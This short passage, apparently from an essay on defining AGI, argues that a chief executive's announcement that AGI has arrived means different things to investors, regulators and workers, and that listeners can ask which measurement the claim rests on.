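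Public announcements are the hardest case. When a chief executive declares that AGI has arrived, investors, regulators and workers apply the term to different decisions, and no single definition suits every decision. Anyone who hears the announcement can still ask which measurement it is based on and whether that measurement matters to their decision.
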